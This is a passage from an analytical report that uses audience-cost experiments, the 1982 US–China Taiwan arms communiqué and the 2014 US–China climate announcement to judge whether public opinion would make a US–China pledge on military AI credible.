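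Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had shown that empty threats are unpopular but had not compared backing down with going to war. Suppose a president would lose 16 points of approval by backing down and 20 by fighting. The audience cost is real, but it gives the president no political reason to fight, so it would not make the threat more credible to a rival who knew the figures. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large experiments on representative samples, measuring approval for every way a crisis could end, including war.

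For an AI pledge, too, the penalty for breaking it has to be weighed against the political damage from keeping it, which could be serious if voters came to believe that the rival was pulling ahead.

### Promises to stay out of a war

Leaders sometimes break promises not to fight. In his first inaugural address, in March 1861, Abraham Lincoln declared that there would be "no invasion" of the southern states. By the end of June he was meeting his war council to authorize an attack at Manassas, Virginia. Woodrow Wilson campaigned for reelection on keeping the United States out of the First World War, then took the country into it in 1917. Levy and colleagues use both cases to show that earlier research had left out leaders who fight after promising not to. If the public values consistency for its own sake, it should punish these leaders as well as those who back down after threatening to fight.

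They tested this in the summer of 2014 on 2,226 Americans recruited online. Everyone read that a country had invaded its neighbor. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president then either sent troops or stayed out. Some of those who read that the president changed course also read that the president had received new information and that military experts agreed with the new decision. The six groups had between 365 and 378 members each.

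| What the president said and then did | Share who approved |
|---|---:|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who took the same action after saying different things. Presidents who stayed out of a conflict were 22 points less popular after threatening to fight than after promising to stay out. Presidents who fought were 12 points less popular after promising to stay out than after threatening to fight. People therefore punished the broken promise only about half as much as the empty threat.

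That comparison isolates the effect of the words. A rival who has already heard the promise needs to compare the president's approval after keeping it and after breaking it. Approval was 10 points lower when the president broke the promise (41% versus 51%) and 24 points lower when the president backed down from the threat (29% versus 53%). A president who cited new information when breaking the promise was exactly as popular as one who kept it. These differences also reflect people's views on fighting, but a real president would take those views into account too.

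Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why people judged the broken promise less harshly than the empty threat. First, people may have given the president the benefit of the doubt. When the story did not mention new information, the share who assumed the president had received some was 8 points higher after a broken promise than after an empty threat. Second, the threat stated exactly what would trigger American action, so anyone could see when the president had failed to carry it out. The promise to stay out had no conditions or time limit, and many people may have understood it to mean "at this time". Levy and colleagues did not test alternative wordings, but their explanation implies that citizens would punish a leader more for breaking a pledge of restraint if it said how long it lasted and what would release the government from it.

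The follow-up questions measured damage to the president separately from damage to the country's credibility. An empty threat raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by more than 30 percentage points, whereas a broken promise raised it by only 8 and did little harm to the general reputation of the United States. But after either one, the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points. Evidently, many people thought breaking the promise would make the country less believable but did not hold it against the president.

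The 12-point penalty may not be stable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes an experiment that repeated the original in July and August 2021. Empty threats were still unpopular, but a president who fought after promising to stay out had as much support as one who had been consistent. The original respondents were also unusually young, with 86% under 44, compared with 44% of American adults. Levy and colleagues found similar effects when they analyzed demographic groups separately, so age may not explain the difference. Together, the two experiments suggest a penalty of between zero and about 12 points for breaking a promise of restraint.

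Stephen Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2014) tests a case closer to a diplomatic agreement, in which a leader's trade policy breaks an international commitment. Americans with no strong views on trade objected to the breach, but those who already had strong views judged the policy on its merits, and the agreement made little difference to them. This is discouraging for an AI pledge, because the groups most likely to notice a breach, such as defense hawks, technology companies and safety campaigners, are also the most likely to have made up their minds about the policy.

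### What Chinese respondents object to

Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. The first two waves, with 3,261 people, used a Chinese version of Tomz's invasion story. Disapproval of the government was 12 points higher when it made a verbal threat and backed down than when it stayed out, close to the American figure. The effect ranged from 5.6 points in February 2014 to 14 in October, and the two waves measured approval on different scales.

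Li and Chen's respondents in China seem to have been willing to criticize their government in a survey, as 40.7% disapproved of what it did in the story and 33% approved. They came from a marketing firm's online panel and were younger, better educated and more urban than the population, so the results represent Chinese internet users better than the country as a whole.

The third wave tested a commitment to take part in a United Nations peacekeeping operation. Li and Chen report that Chinese citizens disapprove substantially of empty commitments as well as empty threats, mainly because they fear for China's international reputation. This is encouraging because it suggests that the Chinese public cares about more than toughness. But the finding may not extend to promises of restraint made to a rival, because a government that fails to send promised peacekeepers looks weak as well as unreliable,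 while one that secretly builds a weapon it promised not to build looks only unreliable.

Li and Chen also asked how people would express their disapproval. A sizable share mentioned social media, the press, government complaint offices or the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Earlier censorship research they cite found that the Chinese authorities tolerate much criticism, even of leaders, but remove posts that could lead to protests. Citizens can therefore complain individually but find it hard to act together, as they would need to do to punish a leader under Weeks's argument. Li and Chen think the government still has reason to worry, because online anger could turn into street unrest.

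In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) tested how the Chinese government's choice of words affects public anger when it fails to act. They ran two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, one using an invented scenario and the other reminding people of selected recent events. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turned out to be empty. Chinese leaders can apparently talk tough and then do nothing without losing public approval, as long as they avoid specific threats.

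Certain explanations make restraint more popular. In Weiss and Dafoe's experiments, as PoliSciData summarizes them, approval rose when the government linked present restraint to future success or recalled past foreign injustices against China. In 2015, Quek and Johnston tested other ways to back down from a crisis, using a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan (*Can China Back Down?*, 2017). Leaders could reduce the pressure to fight by imposing economic sanctions, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the economic cost of war. American military threats risked making the public more hostile and a retreat more difficult.

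These explanations would help a Chinese leader justify signing an AI declaration. They also show how easily a government can reduce public disapproval of its inconsistency. If a leader can retreat from a threat by talking about peace and development, they could presumably retreat from a promise by talking about foreign hostility.

### How leaders adjust the cost

In Fearon's account, a public commitment works because the leader cannot control how the audience will react. But Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that the Chinese government has extensive means of shaping what people think, even though it often tells other governments that popular nationalism prevents it from compromising. A foreign government therefore has to ask whether public anger really limits Chinese leaders or whether they have only made it look that way.

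Some scholars answer that letting anger build is itself a signal. When the government permits nationalist protests, it risks the crowds turning against it, and a government that intended to back down would be less willing to take that risk. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, extends the argument to anger that doesn't lead to street protests. In 2012 China and the Philippines confronted each other over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Chubb argues that a wave of online nationalism drew foreign attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China took control of the reef. The government's visible efforts to manage the outrage also conveyed an assurance that China would carry out its threats only if the Philippines resisted.

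But heated coverage in state media can also precede a retreat. The University of Notre Dame's *The Dog That Barks* (2018) describes Yaping "Frances" Wang's study of 19 Chinese diplomatic crises over territory. When an international tribunal ruled on the Philippines' South China Sea case in 2016, Beijing used a media campaign to calm militant opinion at home and prepare the public for a moderate policy. Tønnesson (2023) similarly argues in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* that China tends to back down amid heavy rhetoric when it risks a major war. Foreign observers who took every angry editorial as evidence that Beijing could not back down would often be wrong.

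A Chinese leader would probably find it harder to use public opinion to support a promise of restraint. Protests are a convincing signal because the government might lose control of them, but crowds are unlikely to gather in Beijing to demand limits on military AI. The government could make a breach somewhat more embarrassing by having state media publicize the pledge and letting Chinese experts explain why it matters. But censors could later delete the coverage and silence the experts, so a government planning to cheat could publicize its pledge in the same way with little risk.

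American presidents cannot censor the press, but they too have some control over audience costs. They choose how specific a commitment is, and they usually know more than the public about the intelligence that might justify abandoning it. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that both matter a great deal.

### Why so few leaders seem to have paid

Historians and scholars who work from case studies have mostly been skeptical of audience costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), searched crises since 1945 for signs of them and found hardly any. Leaders generally avoided threats that would clearly commit them, because they thought such threats unwise. The public cared more about the policy than about whether it matched what the leader had said, and it worried about national honor whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian governments that were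 threatened did not reason as the theory assumes. In the few cases where audience costs played some part, the public had been hawkish before the leader spoke. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises in *Audience Costs* (2012) and likewise found little evidence that audience costs much affected the outcomes.

Defenders of the theory reply that effective audience costs should rarely be seen. A leader who would be ruined by backing down will make a threat only when ready to fight. The threat then either succeeds or leads to war, so the public has no retreat to punish. The leaders who do back down are mostly those who expected little punishment. A historian who looks only at failed threats will find small penalties, even if the prospect of large ones kept other leaders from making threats at all. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics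 of War and Peace*, note that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

The reply explains why punished leaders are rare, but it does not account for all the evidence. If a threat worked because the other side believed that the leader could not back down, the other side's officials should have discussed this among themselves, and their records should show it. Snyder and Borghard's finding about authoritarian governments damages the theory because it concerns this belief. If leaders avoid audience costs by speaking vaguely, that does not help the theory much either, because the costs may be real but leaders are choosing not to use them as signals.

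Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who backs down. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco try to get around it with historical data. They assume that states in long-running disputes behave as a game-theoretic model predicts, and work out how large each country's audience costs must be to produce the recorded pattern of threats and retreats. They find that these costs depend on press freedom and the rules for choosing a country's executive, as well as on the type of regime. In their model, larger audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it can commit itself to standing firm, but also discourage others from challenging it. The second effect is stronger, so larger costs everywhere would make the world more peaceful. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely governments' behavior matches the model.

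Selection also affects which promises governments make. A government that expects heavy punishment for breaking its word will promise only what it already intends to do, or use wording so vague that it can never clearly break the promise. A good record of compliance may therefore reflect easy promises, and is weak evidence that fear of public anger kept governments to their word.

### A broken promise of restraint toward a rival

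None of the experiments described here involved AI or an arms agreement. The closest one tested a promise to stay out of a war, and several differences suggest that the penalty for breaking an AI pledge would be even smaller.

The researchers told every respondent exactly what the president had promised and what the president then did. In reality, someone would first have to detect that an AI pledge had been broken, and even then people might disagree about whether the pledge ruled out the program.

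A leader could also use the obvious excuse that new information showed the rival was cheating, which the public could not check because the evidence would be secret. In the 2014 experiment, the whole penalty for breaking the promise disappeared when the president had new information and military experts agreed with the president. In a later survey, Levy and colleagues separated these two elements and found that each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, with new intelligence having a slightly larger effect. They did not test what happens if experts publicly reject the excuse. Legislators or former officials who can see the intelligence and are willing to contradict the president might restore some of the penalty, and in the United States they have the means to do so. In China, a leader would face such contradiction in public only if the party allowed it.

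Hawks may also punish a president less for breaking a promise of military restraint than for backing down from a threat. When a president backs down, they dislike both the inconsistency and the retreat. When a president breaks a promise of restraint, they may dislike the inconsistency but welcome the result, particularly if they distrust the rival. Doves have reason to object to both, so the leader would mainly have to fear their reaction. A president whose supporters are mostly hawks would then have little to lose by breaking the promise, and a rival government could work this out too. In China, the popularity of bluster in territorial disputes suggests that many citizens would also forgive a breach that they saw as standing up to the United States.

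Leaders may be somewhat less likely to break a promise made in front of other countries. Li and Chen's respondents cared about how China looked to the world, and a commitment to the United Nations has many more beneficiaries than one to Washington. The Chinese public might therefore mind a breach more if China had also made the pledge to states the public does not see as rivals. This is a guess based on an experiment about peacekeeping, but researchers could test it by changing only the pledge's recipient.

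Audience costs also have a limit that applies whoever the recipient is. In *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, Moon and Souva (2016) argue that these costs can help when states are unsure of each other's intentions, but that there is no theoretical reason to expect them to matter when conflict comes from a commitment problem. In a commitment problem, a state cannot credibly promise how it will behave later, even if everyone understands what it wants now. An AI pledge involves both problems. Each government doubts the other's sincerity, and must also consider what even a sincere government would do if a technical breakthrough made cheating far more valuable. Losing a few points of approval might deter a small violation today, but would matter little to a government that could gain a decisive military advantage by cheating.

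## The 1982 US–China communiqué on arms sales to Taiwan

On August 17, 1982, the United States and China issued a joint communiqué in which Washington promised to limit its arms sales to Taiwan. Ten years later, it agreed to sell the island 150 F-16 fighters. Both the promise and the sale were public, so domestic audiences had every opportunity to punish the US government for breaking a promise of restraint.

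### The wording

The two governments established diplomatic relations in 1979 without settling the issue of US arms sales to Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which requires the United States to supply the weapons that the president and Congress judge Taiwan needs for its defense. Beijing wanted an end date for the sales. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2012) quotes James Lilley, who ran Washington's unofficial embassy in Taiwan, as recalling that Reagan refused to end them, even at the risk of a downgrading of relations. China dropped its demand for a date.

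In the communiqué (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1982), the United States said that its arms sales to Taiwan "will not exceed, either in qualitative or in ...", the level of the years since 1979. It also said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales and that it "intends to reduce gradually" its sales, leading to a final resolution "over a period of time". China called Taiwan an internal affair and described peaceful reunification as its "fundamental policy", but did not promise never to use force.

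The cap on arms sales is the only firm commitment, and even its meaning is open to argument. The "level" could mean the year with the highest sales or the average, with or without an adjustment for inflation. The United States could change its intention to reduce sales, the "period of time" is unspecified, and a "final resolution" need not mean that sales stop. Only the phrase "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides" connects the American limits to China's policy of peaceful reunification.

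Drafts in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Taiwan Arms Sales Volume II 1982* (2025) show that the two sides disputed the connection between China's peaceful policy and the cap on arms sales. The American draft of July 14 noted the policy and began the next paragraph, on the cap, with "Therefore". China's draft of July 17 removed "Therefore" and a description of the policy as one "that will not change". It also replaced an American expectation that sales would fall with a statement that the United States "will gradually reduce" them. As compromises, the final text connected the two passages with "Having in mind" and said that the United States "intends" to reduce sales.

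Two members of the National Security Council staff, Donald Gregg and Gaston Sigur, warned that Beijing was trying to remove any link between its conduct toward Taiwan and the American promise. They advised negotiating for a joint text but keeping separate statements as a fallback. Separate statements would have let each government explain its own view of that link, but would also have made their disagreement public.

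### What Washington told everyone else

On the day of the communiqué, Reagan sent his secretaries of state and defense a memorandum on how to interpret it. The American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US embassy, later published the memorandum in *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*. Reagan wrote that American willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. He also ordered them to maintain Taiwan's ability to defend itself relative to China's, in both quantity and quality. This second instruction was hard to reconcile with the cap, because if China acquired better aircraft, Taiwan would need better ones too, even if they exceeded what the United States had been selling around 1980.

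A month earlier, on July 14, Lilley had given Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, what became known as the Six Assurances. The United States had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales, to consult Beijing about them in advance, to mediate between the two sides, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act or to take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and it would never press Taiwan to negotiate. Lilley's instructions, among the cables released by the American Institute in Taiwan, also said that the proposed cap would allow higher sales than in the previous 18 months. American intelligence would watch China's military production and deployments, because Washington would not "be guided simply by Beijing's word", and a more hostile Chinese stance would invalidate any understanding. The message ended with the assurance that "U.S. arms sales to Taiwan will continue."

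The content of the assurances soon became public. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2023) recounts that Secretary of State George Shultz sent Taiwan a reworded version to publish, while Assistant Secretary John Holdridge included the same points in congressional testimony without revealing that Reagan had given them to Chiang. The original cables stayed classified until 2020. The three versions differ in important ways. For example, Lilley's text states that the United States had not agreed to mediate, whereas Shultz's states that it will not mediate.

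Since 2017 Congress has affirmed the assurances in eight laws, without specifying whether all of the assurances should guide policy. The confidential message to Taiwan therefore has support in statute, which the public promise to China never had. In 1982 the State Department's legal adviser, Davis Robinson, told a Senate subcommittee that the communiqué was not an international agreement and imposed no obligations under international law.

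### A condition that Beijing knew about and rejected

A government can later cite a secret condition as an excuse, but the condition cannot influence a rival that does not know about it. If China had believed the promise was unconditional, it would not have known that threatening Taiwan could bring more American weapons to the island, so it would have had no added reason to hold back. When Washington later invoked the condition, Beijing would reasonably have suspected that Washington had just invented it.

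Beijing knew about the main condition, since its negotiators had struck out the word that expressed it. Reagan also mentioned it publicly in his statement of August 17, included in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982* (2020), when he said that sales would continue "with the full expectation" that China's approach would remain peaceful. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, replied that the United States had no right to demand a peaceful settlement as a precondition for ending the sales. In October, according to The Press' *China raps U.S. over arms aid* (1982), China's official news agency accused Reagan for the first time of violating the communiqué, over a remark that arms aid would continue until there was a peaceful settlement.

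Reagan's order to preserve the military balance was in a classified memorandum. It meant China's arms purchases could lift the cap on US sales to Taiwan. If Washington had announced this, Beijing would have had a reason to consider Taiwan's likely response before buying new aircraft, though Beijing might also have refused to sign the communiqué. The Trump administration declassified the memorandum in August 2019. The Congressional Research Service (2020) explains that the administration wanted to emphasize the link between arms sales and China's conduct at a time of military intimidation. China Daily reported that a Chinese government spokesman called the memorandum "totally wrong and invalid".

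Each government therefore signed knowing that the other read the central sentence differently. The communiqué was good evidence that both wanted to stop quarreling in 1982, but it did little to show what either would do if Taiwan's defenses weakened.

### How much Washington sold

China asked the United States to improve the atmosphere by delaying its notice to Congress of the next fighter sale. Shultz advised Reagan against delaying. Two days after the communiqué, the administration notified Congress of a plan to supply 60 F-5 fighters, an older type that Taiwan already flew, for $622 million over two and a half years.

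Martin Lasater, an analyst sympathetic to Taiwan, compiled the early figures in a paper now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Taiwan* (2025) file.

| Year | American arms sales to Taiwan |
|---|---:|
| 1979 | $598 million |
| 1980 | $601 million |
| 1981 | $295 million |
| Fiscal 1983 (ceiling) | $800 million |
| Fiscal 1984 (ceiling) | $780 million |

The State Department reconciled the ceilings with the communiqué by adjusting for inflation, which made the $598 million of 1979 equivalent to $830 million and kept sales below the level of the years with the highest sales. But the three base years averaged $498 million, or about $690 million after the same adjustment, so both ceilings exceeded the average. At the planned reduction of $20 million a year, sales would not have reached zero until 2023.

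Officials had more trouble with the limit on quality. In July 1983 the administration proposed a $530 million package that included types of missiles Taiwan did not have. Beijing protested that the package "seriously contravenes" the communiqué but did nothing more. Lasater suggested that a future administration could justify selling better aircraft with a "qualitative index", modeled on the inflation index.

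### The F-16 sale

In the summer of 1992, George H. W. Bush was running for reelection. General Dynamics, which made the F-16 in Fort Worth, Texas, had announced plans to cut 5,800 jobs there by the end of 1994. The Texas Observer (1992) reported in August that Democrats were accusing Bush of blocking a sale of up to 180 F-16s to Taiwan for fear of upsetting China. In September it wrote that Republican hopes in the state depended on winning the Dallas–Fort Worth area by a wide margin.

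Taiwan had an alternative supplier. One appeal for the F-16 sale, held in the George Bush Library, warned that France was close to selling Taiwan Mirage fighters, nuclear power plants and railroad equipment in a package that could be worth at least $25 billion. Selling just 60 F-16s that year would bring in $3 billion, about twice the value of all American arms sales to Taiwan from 1979 to 1981. Another appeal in the library argued that Taiwan needed modern aircraft to counter Russian-designed Su-27s and MiG-31s.

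On September 2, Bush went to the Fort Worth plant to announce the sale of 150 F-16s. In *Remarks to General Dynamics Employees in Fort Worth, Texas* (Bush, 1992), he told the workers that the sale would help keep the peace in Asia and conformed with American law. He insisted that it did not change the commitment to the communiqués: "We keep our word". He said the 1982 text was important because it promoted peace and stability "through mutual restraint". Nine days later, according to a chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies, he announced a $9 billion sale of F-15s to Saudi Arabia at another aircraft plant, in St. Louis. The venues suggest that jobs and votes weighed heavily in the timing.

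The sale was easy to defend legally, because the Taiwan Relations Act was a statute and the communiqué was a statement of policy, so the president could follow the Act where the two conflicted. It was harder to argue that the sale kept the communiqué's promise. State Department press guidance in the George Bush Library (1992) described the F-16s as "configured for defensive purposes", but the communiqué had capped the quality of all arms, including defensive ones. Bush also could not easily claim that China had abandoned its peaceful policy, because in the same speech he praised the "great strides" that Taipei and Beijing had made in reducing tensions. Reagan's order to preserve Taiwan's relative strength, which was still classified, supported the sale better than anything Bush said in public.

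### What Beijing did about it

China protested vigorously. Taiwan Today (1992), a Taiwanese government magazine, called the dispute perhaps the greatest rift between Washington and Beijing in decades. But China did not carry out its 1982 threat to downgrade diplomatic relations.

Histories of the episode often mention two acts of retaliation. China stopped attending talks among the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council on limiting arms sales to the Middle East. This was a fairly direct response, and an easy one for China, which sold arms to the region and would have been subject to the limits. The other supposed reprisal, the transfer of M-11 missiles or their components to Pakistan, is harder to attribute to the F-16 sale. The United States had already penalized Chinese companies in 1991 over missile dealings with Pakistan, so the trade began before Bush approved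 the F-16s, though their sale may have weakened Beijing's reasons for stopping it.

These responses harmed American policy but hardly harmed Bush in Fort Worth, where keeping the promise was the greater political risk. Much the same had been true in 1982, when an administration official complained in talking points that newspapers made it seem the United States had given something away, and argued that it hadn't. Bush carried Texas but lost the presidency, so the election does not prove that voters rewarded the sale. But his opponents in Texas had attacked him for restraint, which is the reverse of an audience cost. In the experiments on promises to stay out of a war, the public penalty for breaking the promise was small or absent, whereas in this case domestic politics favored breaking it.

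### Did the communiqué restrain anything?

The best evidence that the communiqué restrained US arms sales is that Taiwan asked for an advanced fighter for ten years and did not get one. Officials who opposed a sale could cite the communiqué, and those who favored one had to explain why it was compatible with the text. The State Department also published ceilings on sales, and the second was lower than the first.

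But the Reagan administration had turned down the advanced fighter in January 1982, seven months before the communiqué, saying Taiwan had no military need for it. The administration also wanted China's help against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, and Bush approved the F-16s less than nine months later. This timing suggests that Washington had held back more because it valued China's cooperation than because of its promise, although job losses and the French offer came at about the same time.

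Later sales suggest that the communiqué had even less effect. The Congressional Research Service (2001) counts $9.5 billion in government-to-government arms agreements between the United States and Taiwan from 1992 to 1999, or about $1.2 billion a year. That is well over twice the 1979–1981 average before adjusting for inflation, though the two sets of figures may not measure sales in the same way. *Threading the Needle*, an EastWest Institute study by Kok and Firestein from early in Barack Obama's second term, used inflation-adjusted deliveries instead of announced sales. It found that neither country had consistently kept its 1982 commitments, in China's case because it had built up its missiles opposite Taiwan. The study's sponsors included the China-United States Exchange Foundation, but Shultz, who had recommended the communiqué to Reagan, endorsed the conclusion about both sides.

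Beijing still uses the text to press its case. In September, Hunnicutt, Lee and Blanchard (2026) reported in *Exclusive-China's Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* that Xi might raise the communiqué with Trump at the US National Archives. A $14 billion arms package for Taiwan had been waiting for months. In June, Sim (2026) had reported in *Trump backs 'Six Assurances' to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline* that an American diplomat reaffirmed the Six Assurances without saying when the sale would go ahead. According to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, Beijing was believed to have threatened to cancel the summit if Washington approved the package. If that threat caused the delay, Trump held back to avoid losing a meeting he wanted. The summit took place, and neither government mentioned Taiwan in its published list of results, as the Taiwanese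 journalist 李 (2026) noted in *「817公報」再成談判籌碼*.

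## The 2014 US–China joint announcement on climate change

On November 12, 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Beijing what each country intended to do about its greenhouse gas emissions after 2020. The announcement set numbers and dates that anyone with emissions data could check, whereas the 1982 communiqué had left the two governments arguing about what its cap on arms sales meant. The United States missed its 2025 target. By then Obama had been out of office for eight years, while Xi was still in office.

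### Two targets in one text

In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States "intends to achieve" an emissions cut of 26–28% below its 2005 level by 2025 and to make "best efforts" to reach 28%. China "intends to achieve" a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030, to try to peak sooner, and to get around 20% of its primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030. The State Department recommends the verb "intend" for nonbinding texts. Neither country's targets depend on the other's, and the text has no procedure for checking them.

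The American target covers the whole economy and sets an emissions level for a particular year. The Chinese target covers only carbon dioxide, lets emissions rise for about 15 more years and sets no limit on how high they can peak. It is also harder to verify, because a peak can be recognized only after several years without a new high.

The two governments issued a single text, although each government's version named its own country first. The version in China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) has the same wording for the targets as the American one. In substance, the announcement was closer to two matched statements, because each government had chosen its own target and could change it without changing the other's.

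Much of the text was meant for third countries. Obama and Xi hoped that announcing early would "inspire other countries" to offer ambitious targets before the Paris climate conference of December 2015.

### What the words added to existing plans

The US government did not rely much on China's word. The White House fact sheet, *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, predicted that China's emissions would peak before 2030 because of its economic reforms, its plans to reduce air pollution and Xi's call for an "energy revolution". It estimated that the 20% non-fossil energy goal would require another 800–1,000 gigawatts of nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity, close to the total capacity of the US power system.

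Investment on that scale is a sunk cost, but it is weak evidence of China's goodwill toward the United States or even of its concern for the climate, because a government that only wanted cleaner air and less imported fuel might have built the same wind farms. This hardly mattered to Washington, which needed to know whether China would meet the target. China's own reasons for meeting it were better evidence that it would do so than a promise was.

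Beijing could examine American regulation in the same way. In June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have cut power-plant emissions to 30% below the 2005 level by 2030. The White House said that the United States could reach its new target "under existing law", so Obama did not need new legislation. But a later president can undo agency rules. The timetable increased this risk, because the pace of cuts had to rise from 1.2% a year before 2020 to at least 2.3% a year between 2020 and 2025, when Obama would be out of office.

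The opposition was also public from the start. Mitch McConnell, the incoming Senate majority leader, called the agreement an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). China Daily's report mentioned the "outright denial" of climate change that Obama faced in Congress. Beijing had good reason to doubt that the policy would last, though it had equally good reason to believe that Obama was sincere.

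The announcement revealed some new information, since China had never before agreed to a peak in its emissions, but it mostly coordinated existing plans. The White House said it could meet its own target with powers it already had, and it expected China's emissions to peak before the date in the text. Both governments gained from publishing together, because the largest emitters had now gone first and other countries had less excuse to wait. Obama and Xi issued further joint statements in September 2015 and March 2016. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) credits their leadership with galvanizing action around the world. The White House was praising its own diplomacy, but nearly every country did join the Paris Agreement.

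Leaving the targets unconditional may have helped. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries and found that a government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad only if the pledge was unconditional. But an unconditional pledge gives the other side no incentive to keep its own.

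### The American reversals

In 2015 the United States submitted its 2014 target as its pledge under the Paris Agreement. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before it took effect, and in June 2017 Donald Trump announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement. Joe Biden rejoined the agreement in early 2021 and set a steeper target for 2030. In January 2025, on his first day back in office, Trump ordered a second withdrawal.

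It is hard to find any political penalty that Trump suffered for withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. He lost the 2020 election and won in 2024, but voters had so many other concerns that neither result shows whether they punished him for withdrawing. Any penalty for the first withdrawal did not deter him from the second.

Trump had also campaigned against the Paris Agreement in 2016, so leaving it kept a promise to his voters. Obama made the 2014 commitment and Trump abandoned it, so neither had much reason to fear audience costs for breaking his own word. The United States reversed its position three times in eight years, although each president did roughly what he had said he would do. Any damage to the country's reputation fell partly on Biden, who had to offer a new target to governments that had watched Trump drop the last one.

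China did not visibly change course after the United States announced its first withdrawal. It kept its target, and in September 2020, before the withdrawal took effect, Xi tightened the date from "around 2030" to "before 2030". Burning more coal in retaliation would have polluted China's own air and harmed countries that had kept their promises. China's restraint supports the view that its plans had never depended on the American target. It also means that Beijing had no punishment within climate policy that it wanted to use. By contrast, a government that feared its rival's military AI could both punish the rival and protect itself by resuming its own program.

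### Where both countries stand

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates that American emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, to 18% below the 2005 level. The United States therefore missed its target by 8 to 10 percentage points. The second withdrawal did not cause the miss. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, cites Rhodium's finding that the administration's rollbacks came too late to affect emissions in 2025. Spector (2026) reported in *US Carbon Emissions Rose In 2025 As Coal Produced More Power* that part of the year's increase came from a very cold winter. The loss of the Clean Power Plan and the policies of Trump's first term may have contributed more, but these figures do not show how much.

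The rollbacks matter more for later years. Rhodium had expected American emissions to be 38–56% below the 2005 level by 2035, but Scientific American reports that Rhodium now expects 26–35%. At the low end of the new range, the United States would reach Obama's target ten years late.

China is ahead of schedule on both of its 2014 targets. Myllyvirta (2026) dates the peak in its carbon dioxide emissions to March 2024 in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*. Emissions fell by about 0.3% in 2025 (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months*). In the third quarter of 2026 they fell by 3.1% year on year, the largest quarterly drop since the Covid lockdowns of 2022 (Myllyvirta, 2026, *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*), partly because the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut oil supplies. China still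 has 204 gigawatts of coal power under construction, so emissions could reach a new high, but a peak a few years from now would also satisfy the wording of the 2014 announcement.

China's share of non-fossil energy passed 20% in 2025, five years early, according to official data in GMT8 Press' *Our country's total consumption of non-fossil energy* (2026). Its new energy plan aims for 25% by 2030, according to S&P Global. At the end of 2025 China had 1,840 gigawatts of wind and solar power, according to the official total in Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Most of that was built after the announcement, and it is far more than the White House had thought the 20% goal would require from all zero-emission sources.

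Beating a target so easily is weak evidence that China would make sacrifices to keep a promise. Xi, who has been in charge throughout, has been less faithful to a harder one. In 2021 he said that China would "gradually reduce" its coal consumption between 2026 and 2030, but Myllyvirta notes that the latest five-year plans only call for consumption to "enter a plateau".

### Would the public punish a broken climate pledge?

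The earlier experiments on threats and trade agreements do not show how people judge a nonbinding promise to do something many of them already want. Michael Tomz, whose 2007 experiment measured how much public approval leaders lose by making empty threats, and the political scientist Dustin Tingley have since tested this with climate pledges.

Tingley and Tomz surveyed 2,230 American adults in late 2018 for *International commitments and domestic opinion* (2019). Some read a scenario in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut emissions by 25% within ten years, a figure chosen to resemble Obama's pledge. Others read one in which it had stayed out and pledged nothing. Everyone then compared three policies: a 25% cut that would cost the average household $32 a month, a 10% cut that would cost $10, and no action.

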